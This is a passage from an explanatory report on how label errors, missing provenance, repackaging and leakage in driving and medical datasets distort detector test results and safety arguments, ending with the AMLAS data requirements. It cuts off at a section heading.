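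Checking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree makes the estimate less accurate. The reviewers would confirm the 18 misses and add labels for the 40 pedestrians that the detector had found. The measured miss rate would then fall to 18/940 = 1.9%, because the reviewers would not check for the 60 pedestrians that both the annotators and the detector had missed.

### Counting the missing labels

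Engineers have known about missing labels in driving data for years. Roboflow (2020), a computer vision company, checked 15,000 images that the online school Udacity had released for self-driving projects and found problems in 4,986 of them (33%). Hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label, and 217 images that showed vehicles, street lights or pedestrians had no labels. VentureBeat reported that the images came from daytime drives in and around Mountain View, California, so darkness cannot explain the omissions.

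Roboflow gave only rough counts of the missing labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much more detailed check of four widely used datasets. KITTI and Cityscapes show street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC show a wide range of everyday scenes.

The team labelled the images in three stages. First, three annotators in turn searched each image for one class at a time and put a point on every unmarked object of that class. The team told them to mark doubtful objects too. Second, one annotator drew a tight box around each marked object and another checked it. Third, at least 11 annotators chose a class for each box or answered "can't solve", and their votes became the box's soft label. Experts then removed duplicate boxes.

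In the final stage, the annotators saw a proposed class, which could influence their votes. To measure this, the team had other annotators label a sample of objects without a proposal. For Pascal VOC, the proposed class received 91.5% of the votes on average when annotators saw it and 84.5% when they did not. A statistical correction lowered the 91.5% to 87.7%. KITTI showed no such bias.

The table shows how many objects had labels before and after. Experts searched a sample of 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) to estimate how many objects still lacked labels.

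| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Change | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Some of the increase comes from a different labelling rule. COCO often has one box for a whole crowd or pile of fruit, while the new annotations mark each item separately, which raised the number of labelled carrots from 371 to 2,039. Wrong classes were rare by comparison. An expert checked 200 original labels from each dataset and found between one and six that were certainly wrong.

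### Small objects and "don't care" regions

The number of labels missing from KITTI depends heavily on the criterion. If every object counts and more than half of the annotators must agree on its class, the original labels lack 22,710 objects, or 57.4% of the original number of labels. Under a stricter criterion of at least 40 pixels in height and 80% agreement, they lack 961 objects, or 2.4%. Both figures describe the original labels, so the difference comes from the criterion and not from the re-annotation.

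Many of the missing objects lie in KITTI's "don't care" regions, where the original team knew there were objects but chose not to label them individually. The next table counts missing labels at the looser level of agreement.

| Minimum height | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22,710 | 6,650 |
| 25 pixels | 4,530 | 1,865 |
| 40 pixels | 1,179 | 545 |

About 71% of the missing objects are in "don't care" regions, and about 95% are less than 40 pixels tall. KITTI's makers left out many of these objects on purpose, so not all of them are mistakes, but a car can still hit a person whom the labelling rules exclude.

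Engineers can convert a minimum height in pixels into a maximum distance. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.75 metres tall appears 720 × 1.75 / d pixels high at a distance of d metres. The person's height falls to 40 pixels at about 32 metres, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in 2.3 seconds. At 80 metres, the range in the earlier stop-sign requirement, the height is only 16 pixels. A test that ignores everything under 40 pixels therefore provides no evidence about pedestrians at that range.

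The criterion also changes which dataset looks better. Cityscapes has far fewer missing labels than KITTI under the looser criterion (8.4% of the original number), but more under the stricter one (3.6%). In KITTI, COCO and Pascal VOC, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones when only large, clear objects count. Some of the boxes counted as misplaced could actually be missing labels, because an unlabelled person standing next to a labelled one can overlap that person's box.

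### What new labels do to test scores

Penquitt and colleagues also tested six detectors against the original and new labels. Average precision (AP), the measure they used, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and places boxes more accurately. They conclude that scores depend strongly on the labels but rankings stay largely stable. This matches the results on COCO and Pascal VOC, where the best detector lost five or six points and only detectors with similar scores changed places. On Cityscapes, all six scores rose and one detector moved from fourth to second, while scores on KITTI changed far more.

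| Detector | Trained on KITTI's original labels | AP with original labels | AP with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | no | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLOv8-World | no | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | no | 9.3 | 9.6 |

Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, went from fourth place to first. Some of its detections that had counted as false alarms probably counted as correct under the new labels. The scores of the three detectors trained on KITTI fell by more than half.

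Small objects cannot explain the whole drop, since RT-DETR-L's score for large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. When the team trained the same detector on the new labels, its AP rose by 34.1 points against the new labels and fell by 44.0 points against the original ones. The detector apparently learned the habits of whichever annotators labelled its training data. Those habits can include whether to extend the box around a partly hidden person to cover the hidden part. Penquitt and colleagues acknowledge that an independent comparison would need a third set of annotations or another task.

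An AP of 78.5 on KITTI mainly measures agreement with KITTI's labels, so a safety engineer cannot treat it as an estimate of how many road users the detector would find.

### Why reviewers have to search whole images

A year earlier, some of the same researchers had examined only KITTI's pedestrians. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, re-annotated 1,497 images with 896 original pedestrian labels. They first counted pedestrians who were at least 25 pixels tall, outside "don't care" regions and recognised with high agreement. Of these, 97 had no label and 109 had a badly fitting box, which gives an error rate of

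206 / (206 + 896) ≈ 18.7%

The study reports this as at least 18% missing or inaccurate labels. A size limit of 40 pixels would reduce that figure to about 13%, so the lower bound depends on which pedestrians are counted. Without the limits on size and region, and with a lower level of agreement, the rate was 49%. The study also found 85 boxes that did not contain a pedestrian.

A reviewer can check an existing label by looking at one box, but has to search the whole image to find a missing one. In the earlier example, a reviewer could check all 900 boxes and never notice the 100 unlabelled pedestrians.

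Software can flag possible missing labels where a detector finds a pedestrian but the dataset has no label. In the pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues looked for 330 known errors this way. One detector found 260 of them, while another found 186 and missed 44%. When smaller and less certain pedestrians were included, the software missed up to 66%. The detectors rarely proposed small objects because they had seen few in training. A dataset that leaves out small pedestrians can therefore produce a detector that is poor at finding those omissions.

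In the 2026 study of four datasets, checking every unmatched detection on KITTI would find almost all the label errors, but only about one flagged place in 56 would be a real error. Checking only the detections with the highest detector confidence gave a better balance, finding 62% of the errors, and 57% of the flagged places were real. On Cityscapes, the same approach found only 44% of the errors, and 28% of the flagged places were real. Three purpose-built methods did worse on this test, although such methods do well on artificial errors. One of them did best on KITTI when only large, clear errors counted.

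Another way to find label errors is to train a network on deliberate ones. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) deleted some labels, changed the class of others and added false ones, then trained a network to find the changes. They identified 459 real errors in Cityscapes. The later re-annotation found 7,719, many of them involving objects smaller than those the network had trained on.

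### Majority and adjudicated labels in medicine

Adding more annotators does not always help in medicine, because experts often disagree about what an image shows. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how five radiologists independently labelled 500 cases from the test set of CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. All five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 32 cases, and all five ruled it out in 200. The radiologists disagreed about the other 268.

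The simplest way to get one label from several readers is a majority vote. For *Ran Score* (2026), six radiologists labelled chest X-ray reports without consulting one another, and a label needed at least four votes. This is quick and stops a senior colleague from dominating, but it can outvote the one reader who noticed something subtle. Suppose each reader has a 40% chance of spotting a faint fracture, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three readers spot it is

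3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

With 11 readers, the chance that a majority reports the finding falls to 25%. Adding readers makes the majority label less reliable whenever each reader is more likely than not to miss the finding.

In adjudication, the readers discuss disagreements until they settle them, or a more expert reader decides. A reader who has seen the fracture can point it out to the others. This may be why the retinal model described earlier made 30% fewer errors with labels that specialists had discussed than with majority labels. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found a similar pattern in a search for errors in medical text. The first annotators mostly agreed that a passage had no error, while the medical experts and fact checkers who adjudicated found errors more often. The two groups judged different subsets, so the comparison does not give a rate of missed errors.

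Adjudication costs more, so teams often limit it to disagreements. In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), a study of stroke records, experts adjudicated 20 randomly chosen disagreements between an AI system and hospital staff for each of eight variables. The two senior physicians' votes were worth 0.7 each and the four medical students' votes 0.8 in total, so the students could decide the label only when the physicians disagreed. If the AI system and the staff made the same mistake, no expert reviewed it, just as nobody would review the 60 pedestrians in the earlier example.

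An AI system can also look more useful than it is when the labels used to train it and the labels used to test it share the same mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public collection, with and without help from a model trained on that collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays again without seeing the original labels, and settled disagreements at a meeting. They judged five of the 25 X-rays labelled healthy to be arthritic and 14 to be indeterminate. They also judged nine of the 25 X-rays labelled arthritic to be indeterminate.

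On the 27 X-rays with a clear answer under the new grades, help from the model raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The apparent benefit had come mostly from the indeterminate X-rays. The new grades may also be wrong. Before the meeting, the three readers' agreement on whether a knee was arthritic had a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also gave higher grades overall, so they may simply have applied a stricter standard.

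Baltay and colleagues repeated their analysis with the indeterminate X-rays left out, counted as healthy, and counted as arthritic. A safety engineer can do the same with objects that may or may not be pedestrians. If a detector meets its requirement whether or not these objects count as people, the ambiguity does not affect the result. If it passes only when they are left out, the safety claim depends on a labelling decision that the engineer has to justify.

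### Re-annotation as a repair

Re-annotation is affordable for a test set but expensive for a large training set. Annotators in India worked 5,000 hours on the four-dataset study at €4.50 an hour, which cost €22,500, not counting the experts' time. There were about 27,500 images, so each took roughly 11 minutes on average.

The search for objects can take up much of that time. COCO has 80 classes, three annotators check each image for each class, and one check takes 2.5 seconds on average:

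80 × 3 × 2.5 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes per image

COCO's training set has about 118,000 images, so this stage alone would take nearly 20,000 hours, four times the project's budget. The team therefore re-annotated only the 5,000 validation images. Annotating medical images would cost far more per hour, because clinicians would have to do it.

Quick repairs can make labels worse. In the pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues compared several ways of checking a box. The quickest was to ask 11 people whether it contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds of their combined time. Measured against the study's most careful labels, this introduced several hundred errors, and the low-quality methods added more errors than they removed. With 11 votes, the 95% confidence interval for a soft label was about 0.41 wide on average, so a few different voters could move a box across the threshold.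 The most careful labels combined two simpler questions, whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and used about 48 votes per box. They took about 125 seconds per box, plus 104 seconds to draw it.

Half of the KITTI boxes in the later four-dataset study had only 11 votes. That study used a different question, so its error rate may differ, but its soft labels are still rough estimates. The new annotators also missed objects that the original annotators had labelled. The team reviewed 849 KITTI boxes that appeared only in the original labels and accepted 594 as valid. A repair should therefore compare the old and new labels instead of replacing one set with the other.

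### Labels made by models

Software can label far more images than people can, and it produced the labels for the largest public chest X-ray collections by extracting them from radiologists' written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, describe a report that concluded there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, yet the software labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia. Two radiologists also reviewed the labels on a subset of images from two of the collections, and their judgements differed substantially from the labels. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences between radiologists, or information that the reporting radiologist had and the reviewers did not.

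Rafferty and Rajan consider software-generated labels good enough for training but not for showing that a model matches the consensus of radiologists. If the test labels come from the same software, a model that has learned the software's mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. They recommend having experts check a representative subset, since relabelling hundreds of thousands of images by hand is impractical.

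In driving data, a model's bounding boxes can fit objects better than the original human ones. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) relabelled KITTI images themselves to create a reference. The original labels had an average overlap (IoU) of 84.7% with the reference, and a detector's boxes had 86.9%. When 120 people reviewed the detector's boxes, those working without guidance raised the average to 88.3%. Those who saw colours showing where the detector was unsure of a box's edges raised it to 89.0% and worked 7% faster.

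Without the colours, reviewers tended to adjust boxes that were already accurate and leave the most uncertain ones alone. The advantage of the colours was small, and across all images it was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the quality of the detector's initial boxes. Colouring boxes also cannot help a reviewer find a pedestrian the detector missed, so this kind of review is better at correcting misplaced labels than adding missing ones.

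Language models that grade other systems' answers have a similar weakness. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of advice on treating children in which the models agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale. When asked for a pass or fail, however, they passed 89–100% of the answers the physicians had rated unsafe. High overall agreement can hide this problem when unsafe answers are rare. If physicians rate 2% of answers unsafe, a model that passes every answer still agrees with them 98% of the time. A developer who uses a model to label test data therefore needs to know what share of the dangerous cases the model catches, measured against labels from clinicians who haven't seen the model's labels.

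## How do errors pass from one dataset into later datasets and models?

Labels made by a model can end up in a public dataset, where a later developer may mistake them for clinicians' labels. Faults also spread when someone repackages public data, releasing it again as part of a new dataset, or when a team builds on another team's trained model. People who copy data often leave out its provenance, the record of who collected it, where, when and how, and what has been done to it since. Later users then can't trace a fault to its source or tell whether two datasets share a source.

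### Two health datasets of unknown origin

Kaggle, a website owned by Google, hosts over 550,000 user-uploaded datasets. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two of them, one for predicting strokes and one for predicting diabetes. It used the nine questions about data provenance in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for medical prediction models. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

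The stroke dataset covers just over 5,000 supposed patients, and its uploader said the source was confidential. The diabetes dataset covers 100,000, and its uploader declined to name the source, citing privacy rules. These details come from *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, in which the Estonian public broadcaster's ERR Novaator summarizes a report in Nature.

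The data also looked wrong. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values. Real medical records have gaps because patients skip appointments or drop out of studies. According to ERR Novaator, the 100,000 people in the diabetes dataset had only 18 different blood glucose values between them.

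These oddities do not prove that anyone invented the data. Rounding can produce repeated values, and deleting incomplete records can remove the gaps. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify the authenticity of either dataset, and that neither should inform research or practice. Whether the data were invented makes little difference to a developer, because even if the patients are real, nobody knows who they were or how doctors diagnosed their strokes.

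Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that built prediction models from the two datasets. ERR Novaator counted 104 that predicted strokes and 21 that predicted diabetes. There was evidence that three models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited one model. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that another 11 were built into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online in July 2026.

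The evidence of clinical use seems to come largely from the papers themselves. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third that said its model was being deployed in a local heart clinic. Nobody has shown that any patient came to harm, and ERR Novaator notes that it is unclear how much clinics use the models. A wrong prediction could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment or give an unnecessary one.

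One of the model builders told Nature that developers often use public datasets just to test their methods, and that her team never meant to draw clinical conclusions. Kaggle likewise says such datasets are for benchmarking, not for use as medical evidence. This is a fair defence of a paper that only compares algorithms, but 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations, according to The Medical Republic.

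### How citations and copies hide the source

Eighty-six review articles cite models from the 125 studies. Adrian Barnett, one of the study's authors, told Retraction Watch that this has a laundering effect, because few readers of a review go back to check the original data. For example, ten of the papers reviewed in *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* used data from Kaggle, and only three used electronic health records.

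Researchers can then mistake a dataset's popularity for proof of its quality. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author cited 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that in July another team justified using the stroke dataset by saying that more than 100 research articles had used it, a figure the team took from Barnett's criticism of the dataset.

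Studies that use the same dataset do not independently confirm one another. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease models and recorded which ones shared data, to avoid counting repeated use of one dataset as replication. Only four of the 169 had tested their model on an independent external cohort or dataset. For diabetes, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) cites a review in which 71% of prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 used the same 768 records of Pima women in Arizona, collected in the 1980s.

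Repackaging a dataset can remove the signs that made Gibson and colleagues suspicious. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) describes merging three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions into 143,960 patient records. The process deletes duplicates and fills in all missing values, so checking the merged dataset for duplicates or an unnatural lack of missing values would reveal nothing about the original files. The description doesn't name those files, so a reader cannot tell whether the questioned stroke dataset is among them.

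Filled-in values can also look like measurements. Kishore and Navaneethan combined 100,000 clinical records with 253,680 records from a telephone survey that included no blood tests. They gave every survey respondent the median glucose value, so about 72% of the combined training records had the same invented number. A model trained only on the clinical records had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.848 for a model trained on the combined records. They attribute the gap to the filled-in values, but the two scores also come from different groups of people. When they used the clinical model for patients with blood tests and the combined model for everyone else, the overall AUC rose only to 0.850. This suggests that the main problem was the missing blood tests, which no method of filling in values could replace.

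Sometimes the only sign that a dataset was copied is the wording of its description. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) contains 22,419 patient records and lists no source. Its description matches that of a *Stroke prediction dataset* from Kaggle, including the misspelling "relavant". The Kaggle dataset, which has been questioned, has only about 5,000 patients, so if the new dataset was built from it, the origin of the other 17,000 or so records is unknown.

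A sound dataset can also mislead when its description gets lost. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, reports that three papers used her team's public dataset to test models that detect lies from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, although the dataset contains no such recordings.

### Why withdrawing a dataset does not withdraw its copies

By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two datasets, according to QUT. Later that month the stroke dataset was still online, and researchers were still training models on it.

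Kaggle did remove a third dataset, a collection of face photographs supposedly of people who had had a stroke. Many actually showed Bell's palsy, a facial weakness with a different cause, and some showed film stars such as Sylvester Stallone. Barnett had told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but the company removed it only after a dental journal complained that it included the journal's copyrighted pictures. The page now shows an error message with no explanation. Kaggle did not tell Retraction Watch how it notifies people who downloaded a dataset before it was removed.

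The journal Scientific Reports retracted a paper on a model trained with these photographs, but at least two other papers published in 2026 used them. Deleting the original dataset does not remove the copies on other people's computers or change models already trained on them. It also makes the copies harder to check, because later users cannot compare them with the original.

### The same scans under several names

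*State of abdominal CT datasets* provides the best count of repackaged data. It reviews 45 public datasets of abdominal CT scans, which together list 47,049 scans, of which only 23,746 are original. The review reports that 51% of cases are reused, although these counts imply 49.5%. Adding up the dataset sizes therefore gives about twice the number of original scans.

One series of datasets begins with 3D-IRCADb, a set of 22 scans from a single French centre, mostly of people with liver tumours. Each later dataset in the table includes scans from an earlier one. The withheld scans are those the publishers kept back, usually for testing.

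| Dataset | Year | Public scans | Withheld scans | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-IRCADb | 2010 | 22 | 0 | none |
| LiTS | 2018 | 131 | 70 | 10%, from 3D-IRCADb |
| CT-ORG | 2020 | 119 | 21 | 94%, from LiTS |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon, liver task | 2020 | 131 | 70 | 100%, from LiTS |

If the 10% refers to all 201 LiTS scans, LiTS includes about 20 scans from the French set, nearly all of it. The Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a multi-task benchmark, then reused all of LiTS for its liver task. A Decathlon user may therefore be using scans first published ten years earlier under another name, along with any peculiarities of the French patients or scanner. Label errors carry over only if the new publisher keeps the old labels, and new annotators can correct them.

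LiTS is one of a few datasets that supply scans to many larger collections, including AbdomenCT-1K, in which 95% of the scans are reused, and FLARE23, which has no new scans.

Merging datasets cannot add patients whom none of the sources recorded. About 75.3% of the contributions to the 45 datasets came from North America and Europe, and most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East contributed nothing. Three assessors also rated the 22 datasets with at least 100 public scans for seven kinds of bias. They rated 16 at high risk of racial bias because they covered too few racial or ethnic groups, 15 at high risk of selection bias because they lacked a realistic range of patients without the disease, and only five at high risk of labelling bias. The 15 datasets at high risk of selection bias are 68% of the 22, more than the 57% given in the review's text.

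The assessors' overall agreement, measured with Krippendorff's α, was 0.727, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.820 for selection bias but only 0.199 for temporal bias, which concerns the period the scans cover, so the temporal ratings are weak evidence. The overall verdicts also need care, because the review's scoring rule puts any dataset with three high-risk ratings in the worst class, "critical", but its table puts two such datasets one class lower.

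Some merged collections got better ratings than their sources. The review rates KiTS, a kidney tumour dataset, critical, but it rates ULS23, which includes scans from KiTS, only moderate. This is reasonable for a rating of variety, since scans from 11 institutions are more varied than scans from one, but it doesn't mean that anyone has corrected the KiTS scans in ULS23.

### Leakage between datasets

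Developers often test a model on a second dataset to see whether it works on new patients. Shared scans can make this test invalid. 94% of CT-ORG's 140 scans is about 131, which is also the number of public scans in LiTS. If these are the same scans, at least 110 of CT-ORG's 119 public scans are also among the 131 public scans in the Decathlon's liver task. A developer who trained on CT-ORG and tested on the Decathlon would then be testing mostly on scans used in training.

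If s is the share of test samples that were also in the training data, the measured result is

measured rate = s × rate on seen samples + (1 − s) × rate on new samples

Suppose a model finds 99% of the tumours in scans it has seen and 80% in new ones. If it has already seen 110 of the 131 test scans (84%), its measured detection rate will be 0.84 × 99% + 0.16 × 80% = 96%. In a hospital, where all the scans are new, it would find only 80%.

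Duplicates within one file cause the same problem, and more copies make it worse. If a random 80% of the records are used for training, the chance that the training set contains at least one of a test record's k other copies is 1 − 0.2ᵏ, which is 99.2% when k is 3.

Developers can also create near-duplicates themselves. A common way to balance a dataset with few stroke patients is SMOTE, which invents new patients between two similar real ones:

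new patient = patient A + λ × (patient B − patient A), with λ between 0 and 1

SMOTE can invent a patient aged 72 by interpolating halfway (λ = 0.5) between real patients aged 70 and 74. If a developer does this before splitting the data, a real patient can end up in the test set while a close imitation ends up in the training set. *Mitigating Data Leakage and Class Imbalance in Explainable AI for Stroke Prediction* tested this with six kinds of model on a public stroke dataset. Applying SMOTE before the split inflated the AUC to as much as 0.99, and the scores fell markedly when the study applied it only to the training data. If someone publishes the balanced dataset without saying which patients are invented, later users cannot avoid the mistake.

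### Lost ages

A repackaged dataset can copy every image correctly but omit information needed to check them. In their survey of children's medical images, Erdman and colleagues found that eight of the 16 repackaged datasets drew on sources that gave patients' ages, and that all eight left the ages out. A developer who uses one of these eight datasets cannot measure how a model performs on children.

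The shortage of children in medical image datasets carries over into large models. MedSAM, a general model for outlining organs and other structures in medical images, was trained on nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines. Its developers gathered these from 26 public datasets without any information on the distribution of ages. Erdman and colleagues estimate that the sources included 14 children among 8,508 patients, or about 0.16%.

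Missing age data misled researchers during the COVID-19 pandemic. MIT Technology Review (2021) describes a review of 415 published tools for diagnosing the disease or predicting patients' risk from medical images, which found none fit for clinical use. Only 62 of them passed basic checks of quality and reproducibility, according to IEEE Spectrum. Sixteen of those 62 used images of children's lungs as their healthy examples without saying so, and were tested on adults with COVID-19. If the datasets had listed patients' ages, any of the 16 teams could have noticed that a model might separate the two groups by age instead of by disease.

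### Labels made by earlier models

When a model drafts labels and people correct them, the model's mistakes can remain in the published dataset. Experts labelled 27 of the 45 abdominal CT datasets themselves and corrected a model's drafts in 17. The eight datasets with the most public scans are all among those 17, so a developer who picks a dataset for its size will probably get labels that a model first drafted.

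Suppose a model trained on perfect labels overlooks 10% of small tumours when it drafts labels for a new dataset, and reviewers restore a third of those. The new labels lack 6.7% of the small tumours. Another team then trains a model on these labels and uses it to draft the next dataset. If m is the share missing from one dataset, e is the share of the remaining tumours that the model overlooks and r is the share of omissions that reviewers restore, the share missing from the next dataset is

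m′ = (1 − r) × [e + (1 − e) × m]

With e = 10% and reviewers restoring one-third of the omissions (r = 1/3), the omitted share rises from 6.7% to 10.7% and then 13.1% over successive generations, and eventually levels off at 16.7%. If reviewers restored two-thirds, it would level off at 4.8%, and the benefit of this more careful review grows with each generation.

The calculation assumes that a model never finds the kinds of tumour that its training labels left out. This is too pessimistic if the omissions are random, because the model has trained on many similar labelled tumours and can find more than its labels contain. The assumption is more realistic when the annotators or models that produce the labels consistently miss the same kind of tumour, such as those below a certain size, because a model trained on those labels learns to treat such tumours as background.

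### Pretrained models

Many developers start with a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Fine-tuning needs less data than training from scratch, but the model starts with whatever it learned from the first dataset, which the developer may never have seen.

A simple model of skin cancer shows when fine-tuning can remove an inherited fault. The model computes a score

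z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and converts it to a probability of cancer, p. Here x₁ measures a real sign of the disease, and x₂ is 1 if the photograph contains a ruler and 0 if not. Suppose that rulers mostly appeared beside cancers in the original data, so the model learned a large weight w₂. Fine-tuning changes w₂ in proportion to the average of

(p − y) × x₂

where y is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise. If the new dataset has no photographs with rulers, x₂ is always 0, the average is 0, and w₂ stays exactly as it was. The model can do very well on the new test images and still call a harmless mole cancerous when a clinician lays a ruler beside it. If the new dataset has rulers beside harmless and cancerous moles alike, the model overestimates the risk for the harmless ones, and training pushes w₂ down.

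In a large neural network, each parameter affects many features, so fine-tuning can weaken or worsen an inherited fault even when the new data contain no examples that trigger it. The developer cannot know which has happened without testing on images that would expose the fault.

The University of Michigan's study of kidney injury is consistent with this pattern, although its model used decision trees rather than a fine-tuned neural network. Adding local patients' data narrowed the model's performance gap between men and women at Michigan, but not among veterans.

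### Deliberate tampering

Deliberate errors can spread by the same routes as accidental ones. Someone who can upload or edit public data could change labels or add misleading examples so that models trained on the data fail in a chosen way. The changes can be small and hard to find. If someone alters 100 images in a set of 100,000 (0.1%), a reviewer who checks 500 random images has about a 39% chance of seeing an altered one, and could still miss the alteration.

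A model trained on the altered data may behave normally except when an input contains a particular pattern, and a test set without that pattern would not reveal the problem. Developers can detect changes made to a file after its release by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the publisher supplies. A matching checksum shows only that the two files are the same, so it cannot rule out problems in the original.

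Barnett suggests that people may upload poor data to Kaggle for recognition, since the site awards rankings and badges to people whose datasets are popular, and they can list these on their CVs. There is no sign that anyone meant to sabotage medical models with the stroke and diabetes datasets.

### When two detectors share a fault

Safety-critical systems often use two detectors so that one can catch what the other misses. If each detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of pedestrians (1% × 1%). The misses may not be independent if the detectors' training data derive from the same earlier dataset, because a single cause can then make both detectors fail together. This is called a common-cause failure.

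Let p be each detector's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both. Then

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Because the detectors share a tenth of their misses, the pair misses about 11 times as many pedestrians as two independent detectors would. A third detector with the same inherited fault would barely help, because all three would still miss the same 0.1% of pedestrians.

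Detectors that use different sensors can also inherit the same errors. In the Deutsche Bahn rail dataset, the camera labels are copies of the laser labels, so if an annotator missed a person in the laser scan, that person would have no label in the camera image unless someone added it later. A laser detector and a camera detector trained on these labels could both learn to ignore the same sorts of people.

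Two detectors can also miss the same pedestrians when their training datasets are unrelated, because some images are hard for both. Suppose 5% of pedestrians appear in hard images, such as foggy ones, and each detector misses 15% of those pedestrians and 0.26% of the rest. Each then misses about 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of image, about 0.11% of pedestrians are missed by both, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent overall.

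A test with good labels can show that two detectors do not fail independently. Suppose each detector misses 1,000 of 100,000 pedestrians. If they fail independently, about 10 pedestrians will be missed by both. If both have learned to ignore the same 100 pedestrians and otherwise fail independently, the number rises to about 108. But if the test labels come from the same source as the training labels and leave out those 100 pedestrians, the test will show each detector missing 900 of 99,900, with about eight missed by both. Independent detectors with that miss rate would also have about eight misses in common, so the engineer would wrongly conclude that the two detectors fail independently.

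## What do safety standards and the law require of reused data?

To avoid that mistake, the engineer needs test labels from a separate source and records that prove where the labels came from. Several standards and laws call for such records, although most are voluntary and few deal with reuse directly. AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on safety cases for learned components, gives the fullest treatment.

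### The data stage of AMLAS

AMLAS divides the work on data into four activities: defining data requirements, generating the data, validating them and writing an argument. Developers derive the data requirements from the model's safety requirements, covering relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give examples that an outsider could check. For a detector on a vehicle, every image must show the scene from a position like that of the vehicle's sensor, which rules out aerial views. An accuracy requirement might require annotators to record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body nearest the road, since "position" is ambiguous when a parked car hides half the person.

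Developers also have to justify the data requirements, because a dataset can meet all of them and still lack night-time data if none of them covers night. They explain in a justification report why data with the required properties are sufficient to train a model that meets its safety requirements, usually drawing on expert review and statistical analysis.

Developers record their decisions and reasons in a data generation log as they collect and process the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite clinical records in which 30% to 80% of values are missing, and describe a team that estimates missing blood pressures from other patients' ages and readings. If the log records that decision, later users can tell that some of the blood pressures are estimates.

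Validation compares the development, internal test and verification data with the requirements, and developers must justify any discrepancies. Some are unavoidable. For example, no team can reasonably film a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car.

The next claim in the argument is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It depends on two narrower claims, that the requirements are adequate and that all three datasets meet them. The justification report is the evidence for the first, and the validation results are the evidence for the second. If a reviewer objects that the data contain no trams, separating these claims makes it possible to tell whether the requirements omitted trams or the data failed to meet them. Showing that the data are sufficient does not show that the model is safe, which needs separate evidence from testing.

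### Extra work for existing data

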